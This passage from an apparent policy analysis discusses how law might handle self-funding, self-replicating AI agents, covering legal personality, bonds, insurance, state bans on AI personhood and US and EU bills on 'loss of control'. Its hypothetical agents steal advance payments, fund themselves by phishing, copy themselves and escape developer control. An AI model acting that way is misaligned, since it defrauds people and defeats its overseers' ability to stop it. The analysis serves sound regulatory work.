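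The logic also works on a small scale. Suppose the invented agent takes $900 in advance payments and delivers nothing. If it then lost all its future customers, it would be worse off after three months, because it would lose its $300 monthly surplus. But if it could start again under a new name, it would lose almost nothing. Trade gives an agent a reason to be honest only if customers can recognise it, so the policy of granting rights needs something like the register in the second clause. A ban would instead punish an agent for honest success and make theft relatively more attractive.

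Copying weakens the argument because, by the time the invented lineage reaches 50 copies, competition has reduced each copy's surplus to zero, so a copy that cheats has no future profit to lose. The right to hold property would also make it easier to rent the servers those copies run on. Salib and Goldstein accept that private-law rights won't solve every problem, and they discuss when to grant them and which duties should follow. Their case is strongest for a few capable systems that plan far ahead and weak for many cheap agents that don't.

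### Limited personality, bonds and state bans

Qu and colleagues consider a narrower idea, a limited legal personality that exists for practical reasons. The agent itself could be sued, fined or restrained, and the law could require it to carry insurance or post a bond, which it would forfeit if it did harm. They compare this status to a company's, and it implies no human-like rights. Because people could use such an agent to take the blame for harm they had arranged, Qu and colleagues would also keep some liability on the people behind it.

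A bond could also slow replication. If every copy of the hypothetical agent had to post $5,000, starting a copy would cost $5,900 instead of $900. The agent would need almost 20 months to save for a copy instead of three, and the removal rate needed to eliminate a lineage would fall from about 33% a month to about 5%. Compulsory insurance at $100 a month would have a smaller effect, lowering that rate to 22%. Both figures assume that hosting companies refuse agents without a bond or a policy, since a stray agent has no reason to get one voluntarily.

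Several American states have moved to deny AI systems any legal personality. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, and Utah followed in 2024 with one that forbids government bodies from granting or recognising it. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would also bar AI systems from owning property. These measures conflict with Salib and Goldstein's proposal and with Qu and colleagues' limited version, but not with any of the four draft clauses, because those put duties on people.

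They do affect the wording, however. A test of what an agent "owns" would never apply in a state where agents can't own anything, so the definition above refers to money that the lineage "could spend". Denying agents property rights doesn't stop anyone from giving an agent the keys to a wallet, and it leaves open who owns the money once the creator has disappeared. American courts can handle part of this without treating the agent as a person, because the government can bring a forfeiture case against property itself. Forfeiture would let a court take the money in the wallet, but not make the agent buy insurance before it harms anyone.

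### Whether current laws have room for the test

If an existing statute used a term such as "loss of control" or "self-replication", legislators could define that term with a break-even test instead of writing a new statute.

California's SB 53 comes close but sets its threshold too high. Its definitions, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, list a model "evading the control" of its developer or user as one way catastrophic risk can arise, and a bill before the Illinois General Assembly has nearly the same wording. The Illinois bill requires harm to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If 50 copies of the invented agent each stole $1,500 a month, they would need more than 1,100 years to steal $1 billion. SB 53 also counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a lineage that funded itself by phishing would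 not qualify.

The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops the injury requirement. A developer would have to report any loss of control of a frontier model, a phrase the bill doesn't define. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, reads it as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment, which the developer would have to report within 72 hours. The commentary recommends that the sponsors write that reading into the text. The lack of a definition leaves room for a break-even test, but the bill covers only models whose training used more than $10^{26}$ operations, and a self-funding agent could run on a much smaller model.

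Even a reportable incident would not be enough to shut anything down. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) explains that emergency orders depend on an "imminent catastrophic risk", so the threshold of 50 people or $1 billion applies again.

The bill is more useful as a model for writing a financial test. It classes a developer as "large" if it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. The calculation includes affiliated companies, is repeated each month, and counts spending regardless of how the accounts classify it. An earlier draft used revenue alone, and *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that a laboratory with plenty of capital and no sales would have had no obligations under it. A break-even test that ignores savings would likewise miss an AI agent with ample savings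 and no income.

Two newer proposals would give regulators broader powers. One is the MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on 3 December 2026, according to Targeted News Service. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). The approval process might include a test of whether the model can earn enough to fund itself.

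The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) lists safety frameworks, incident reports, civil penalties and emergency powers. Hashim and colleagues add that the government could make developers maintain "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", and that developers would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. None of the provisions they describe depends on an agent's finances. The liability rule might do more about uncontrolled agents than a break-even test, because a victim could sue the developer without knowing what the agent earned. It would help less if the developer were abroad or had disappeared.

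An older bill, the U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), counts a "loss-of-control scenario" as an adverse incident. Its Senate text calls for a federal plan summarising what testing has revealed about self-replication and other abilities. The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists self-replication as one possible source. Both texts are better suited to testing what a model can do than to auditing a particular agent's accounts.

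The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a proposed federal framework for relying on measures of loss of control that don't yet exist. A break-even trial would give regulators a measure of only one part of the problem, because an agent that has escaped its developer is out of control whether or not it makes money, and a profitable agent is still under control if its owner can switch it off.

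The test could be most useful when an owner loses interest in an agent. An agent that then keeps paying its own bills hasn't evaded anyone, and an owner who could still stop it but doesn't hasn't clearly lost control. A drafter could cover this case by defining loss of control to include an agent that breaks even for a quarter while no responsible person supervises it.
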